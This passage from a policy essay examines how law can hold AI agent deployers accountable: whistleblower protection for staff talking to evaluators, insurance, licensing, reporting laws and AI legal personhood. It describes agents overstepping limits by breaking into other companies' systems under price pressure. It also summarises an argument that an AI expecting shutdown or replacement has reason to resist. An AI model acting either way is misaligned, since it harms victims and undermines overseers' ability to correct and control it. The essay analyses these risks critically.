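The hardest case so far concerns employees who talked to an outside evaluator rather than the authorities. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. They published a letter denying it on 8 October, and OpenAI responded publicly the next day, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers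 Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not publish what the researchers had shared.

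Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

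Neither side has published enough to settle the matter. A company can have good reasons to keep information such as customers' data or a method of attack from an evaluator, and an employee can break a sensible rule with good motives. But METR could investigate properly only if OpenAI's staff spoke to it freely. If they now think a badly judged message could get them fired, the next evaluator will learn less, even if OpenAI was right about these three.

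California's statute probably would not have settled it either, because it protects reports to the authorities and to people inside the company, and METR is neither. It would be sensible to extend that protection to reports made to any outside evaluator the developer has invited in. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that independent researchers should have the same access as employees during development. They would then depend less on what employees dare to tell them.

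A deployer can avoid some of this by writing the rules before an outsider arrives. The manufacturer's agreement could let any employee show the monitor anything about the agent except a short list of secrets, such as suppliers' bank details. It could also provide a lawyer to resolve doubtful cases within a day. Before dismissing anyone who had talked to the monitor, managers would have to give the monitor their evidence.

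Somebody senior should be personally responsible for protecting these employees. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, though he kept his job. Other chief executives under the same rules learned how much money they could lose by trying to identify an informant.

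## Deployers that corporate penalties do not reach

The manufacturer has money, managers who fear prison, staff who might talk, and a business it wants to keep. The tools described so far all depend on at least one of these. If somebody else runs the purchasing agent, the supplier can still lose $20 million, but the tools may have nobody to act on:

- A start-up with three employees and $1 million in assets runs the agent as a service for small factories.
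- A trading company abroad runs it, with no staff or property in the United States.
- A hobbyist runs it at home on a downloaded model, to find cheap car parts.
- The person who launched it has disappeared, and the agent rents its own servers with cryptocurrency.
- A developer built the model, a software company turned it into a purchasing agent, and a factory set its targets. Each blames the other two.
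- The agent gets into software that 10,000 suppliers share, and does $200 billion of damage before morning.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call defendants judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court orders them to. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. The start-up therefore takes care as if an intrusion would cost $1 million instead of $20 million.

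Suppose that its agent has a 5% chance each year of causing the $20 million loss, and that testing and access controls costing $100,000 a year would cut this to 1%:

| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an intrusion | 5% | 1% |
| Average harm to suppliers | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Start-up expects to pay | $50,000 | $10,000 |

The controls prevent $800,000 of harm a year but save the start-up only $40,000, so it doesn't buy them. The business may also be one that should not exist, even with the controls. If it earns $200,000 a year before these costs, that is less than the $300,000 combined cost of the controls and the remaining harm. But without the controls, the owners expect to pay only $50,000 and keep $150,000, so they carry on.

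A negligence rule works slightly better here than strict liability, because a company with proper controls owes nothing, whereas under strict liability the controls only lower its chance of having to pay. Buying the controls would therefore save the start-up the whole $50,000. That is still too little to make it buy them, but a company with $2.2 million would buy them under a negligence rule (saving $110,000) and not under strict liability (saving $88,000).

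Agents may make such companies more common. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a founder who uses agents instead of a founding team. The agents research the market, build a prototype and forecast revenue for investors without supervision. A company like this can do a lot of business, and perhaps a lot of harm, with few assets.

A rich company can also shield its assets from penalties by moving its AI agents into a poor subsidiary. The manufacturer, for example, could put its purchasing agents in a subsidiary with $1 million. Abbott and Sarch mention an existing answer to this tactic, which is that courts can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owner pay. But American courts usually want evidence that the owner abused the subsidiary, and a lack of money in the subsidiary is seldom enough.

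### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require anyone who runs such an agent to carry $20 million of liability insurance, much as drivers must insure their cars. If the insurer charges the average cost of claims, the start-up pays $1 million a year without the controls and $200,000 with them, so it has a strong reason to buy the controls. It also bears the full $300,000 cost of its business, so it will close unless it can charge its customers more.

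This works only if the insurer can tell how careful the start-up is. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured start-up gains nothing from the controls. The start-up may then be less careful than it was without insurance, when it risked its own $1 million. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds that paying the premium leaves the company with less to lose.

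Insurers should find an agent easier to observe than a human buyer. They could read its permissions and logs every day, test it in a simulation, and raise the premium when the start-up widens the agent's access. If the start-up lies to its insurer, the insurer should still have to pay the supplier and then recover the money from the start-up, as British motor insurers generally must.

Pricing the risk is harder because insurers set premiums from past claims, and agents have a short history. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same night, whereas car crashes mostly happen independently. Some insurers are already wary. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional wording that excludes harm from generative AI. If no insurer would cover agents, a law requiring insurance would effectively ban them.

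The nuclear industry partly solves this problem by pooling liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each large American reactor buys private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, which brings the total cover to roughly $16 billion. AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to monitor the others' safety. But $16 billion would cover only 8% of the $200 billion loss.

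### Minimum assets and licences

A simpler rule would require anyone running the agent to have $20 million in assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could easily pay for the average harm they cause. If the start-up earned $500,000 a year, it could cover the $300,000 cost of operating safely and should stay open, but the rule would close it. In his model, the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Such a requirement can still be better than compulsory insurance if insurers cannot observe how careful companies are, because it doesn't weaken anyone's reason to be careful.

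Licensing doesn't depend on the company's wealth. A regulator could test the agent before the start-up deploys it, and withdraw the licence if the start-up removes the controls. But the regulator has to know which tests matter, and a licensed company still doesn't pay for the $200,000 of harm that remains. It could therefore run too many licensed agents unless it also had to carry insurance.

Deciding which agents need a licence is also hard. Abbott and Sarch consider a register of AI systems and worry that it would have to include nearly all of them, since even a simple program can do unexpected harm. Basing the requirement on what an agent can access would be more practical. An agent that only reads catalogues would need no licence, but one that can log in to other companies' systems or spend more than a set amount would.

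### When everyone blames someone else

The developer says its terms of use forbade hacking. The software company says the factory set an impossible price target. The factory says it bought a product advertised as safe. All three may be partly right, and the supplier has to work out whom to sue without any of their records.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025, as *Beyond Personhood* (2025) notes. Europe's revised product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, will help injured consumers but not a business such as the supplier.

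Abbott and Sarch suggest naming a "Responsible Person" for every AI system in advance. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, then the user if nobody can identify the developer. The parties could agree on someone else beforehand, but a commercial supplier could not pass the role to consumers. The Responsible Person would have a duty to supervise the system, and negligently failing to do so would be a crime. A company that took the role would have to name a senior executive, so that it could not set up a junior employee to take the blame.

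This rule would settle most of the argument. It would also help when two companies' agents do harm by reacting to each other, a danger that Campedelli discusses, because someone would have to explain each agent's part. But it would make the software company answer for the purchasing agent, and that company may have no more money than the start-up.

Making the developer liable too would add a party that can pay. Shavell finds that extending liability this way reduces risk if the richer party can control the poorer one. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can often see what its customers' agents are doing and cut them off. It would probably charge risky customers more and turn some away, which is partly the purpose. The supplier could collect the whole $20 million from the developer, which could then recover shares from the others, so the factory would still have a reason to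 set sensible targets.

### Agents beyond the reach of a court

American prosecutors can charge the foreign trading company, but they may never get it into court. They can seize money that passes through American banks, and the government can forbid Americans to deal with the company. These are serious threats to a company that wants American customers, but one that has already been paid and needs nothing more from the United States can ignore them.

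The police can arrest the hobbyist, and he can go to prison if he meant the agent to break in. But if he only asked it for cheap car parts, he probably lacks the intent for a hacking conviction, and he cannot pay $20 million. Nobody can remotely switch off or retrain his copy of the model, so the developer's last chance to make the model safe is before it releases the weights, the numbers that make up the model. A law could require the developer to test before release whether the model breaks into systems when someone asks for the lowest price. Such a test would still miss some dangers, because users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards with a little retraining.

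An agent with no known operator raises the problem discussed in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which is how to identify the AI that committed an act. Agents can copy themselves, split up and vanish, so a supplier with a record of a login may still not know whether one agent or several made it, or who launched them.

Companies that provide servers and payments can help control all of these deployers except the hobbyist, who uses his own computer. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A broader rule could require providers to record a responsible person for each customer running agents, and to shut an agent down within an hour of a court order. The rule would also need to penalize wrongful shutdowns, since a nervous hosting company loses little by cutting off an innocent customer. Abbott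 and Sarch warn that programs running on a blockchain, a shared network that no single company controls, would be hard to deactivate.

Identification standards like those in Gottheimer's bill could work like car number plates, with each login and payment carrying a number that can be looked up in a register. Honest deployers would comply, but criminals would use false numbers or none, and an agent that signs in with an employee's password might not show its number. The scheme would be more useful if suppliers' systems blocked unnumbered agents and gave numbered ones only limited access.

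A number does little against an agent that works faster than people can respond. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will control agents that act at such speed and scale. Stock exchanges deal with a similar problem by automatically halting trading when prices fall too far. The software that the 10,000 suppliers share could likewise stop any account from reaching more than ten of them in an hour. If someone noticed the intrusion after eight hours, 80 suppliers would have lost $1.6 billion, whereas without the limit all 10,000 would have lost $200 billion. No company could pay the larger sum, so the limit on speed matters much more here than the penalty.

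### Reporting laws

California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report dangers and requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from these developers for each violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

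New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The California and New York acts avoid the mens rea gap in one respect. As Kolt points out, they refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Officials can therefore ask what the model did without finding a person who intended it. However, the acts use this language to describe a risk that developers must manage, and do not make the model or its deployer guilty of the crime.

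SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

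Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. According to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. Under SB 53, developers therefore manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and the government can check it. This approach is sensible, but the law should probably have collected evidence about the first known case of agents breaking into another company. California may soon go further with a new bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, described in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

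The European Union's AI Act also applies to foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output, and it requires some foreign developers to appoint a representative there. The representative gives regulators someone to contact, but not necessarily any assets from which to collect a fine. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the act since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most duties on high-risk uses, which include hiring but not buying parts, until as late as December 2027.

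For most other offenders, the act makes an exception for small companies and caps their fines at whichever ceiling is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million that broke a rule with the 3% limit could pay no more than €30,000. This protects small businesses from ruin, but it further weakens the deterrent for the least careful ones.

All these reporting laws mainly target large developers, which prosecutors and victims can already find. They could still help indirectly with start-ups and hobbyists. If a developer reports that its model, under pressure to cut prices, breaks into computer systems, then insurers, licensing authorities and suppliers can respond before the next deployer uses it. But a report cannot stop an intrusion already under way. An agent that entered one system a minute would enter 4,320 in the 72 hours that New York allows for reporting.

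### Punishing the agent

If a court cannot reach any person or company, it might convict the agent instead. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models. In the first, someone who uses an AI system as a tool for a crime is guilty of that crime. In the second, a programmer or user is guilty if the crime was a natural and probable consequence of what they did. In the third, an AI system that meets every requirement of an offence is itself guilty.

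When no human is at fault, only finding the AI agent itself guilty would help. Abbott and Sarch reject this idea, though they accept that the agent could have legal duties without any rights. Courts would need experts to decide whether a program had something like intent, and legislatures would have to rewrite the rule that a crime requires a voluntary act.

They also fear "rights creep", in which an artificial person gradually gains rights that nobody planned to give it. They give companies as their example. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1933 that corporations with too many rights could dominate the state, and in 2010 the Supreme Court gave them broad freedom to spend on political speech.

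O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains why law-following AI would need legal duties of its own. The law now binds only persons, so an AI system told to follow the law has no legal duties to obey. Direct duties would give developers a clear standard to train towards, but a court would still have nothing to take from the agent when training failed.

### Companies run by agents

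Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that would give agents a legal name and some assets. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) describes it as owned by humans and run by AIs. The supplier would need to know only which A-corp the agent worked for, not which copy of the agent broke in. On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to allow "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents.

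An A-corp, a company run entirely by software, would solve the problem of the missing name, but it could easily have less money than the start-up. If Argentina or anyone else allows such companies, it should require a human officer and insurance from the first day. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a law article which observes that for two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through people whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp without a human officer would break with that practice and gain little beyond saving one salary.

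### Giving agents something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm done to them. The proposal is meant to prevent a catastrophic conflict between humanity and future systems at least as capable as people. But the argument starts from the problem that it is hard to threaten something that has nothing to lose.

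If an AI system shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner will want to switch off or reprogram the old system. A system that expects this has a reason to resist, and the threat of legal penalties will do little to deter it. Its resistance gives people more reason to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

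A right not to be switched off would not end the conflict, because people would be tempted to withdraw it later. Trade is more promising because both sides gain from every bargain. A system might provide a new medicine in return for computing power, and if it attacked, it would lose all future bargains. In one example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each could expect 40% on average. Both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%, and trade would increase the total.

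If an AI system owned property, a court could also impose ordinary penalties, such as fining it or barring it from a market, and match the penalty to the offence. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They would set fines by how much a violation helped the system gain power, since the violation may not have hurt anyone yet. They would not give AI systems rights to privacy, self-improvement or unrestricted self-copying.

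Their own main worry is that a system could use its property to become so powerful that it no longer needed people, and then attack. They think rights still reduce the danger overall, because in their model a moderately powerful system without rights would almost certainly attack anyway. That conclusion depends heavily on the model. If developers can build capable systems that accept correction, people would be giving up control to get a peace they could have had while keeping it. The duties meant to prevent an attack also require inspectors who can tell when a very capable system is hiding something.

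Letting present-day agents own property would help even less. If the purchasing agent had saved $50,000 in commissions, a $20 million judgment could take only that $50,000, so even an agent that cared about money would be as judgment-proof as the start-up, with less to lose. Its deployer might also empty the account before the trial or start a new copy of the agent afterwards. Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* objects that AI personhood would give large companies a liability shield, much as a foreign subsidiary can. A $20 million deposit in the agent's name would prevent most of these problems and compensate the supplier. The same deposit in the deployer's name would compensate the supplier just as well, and would also give the deployer, who can supervise the agent, a reason to do so.
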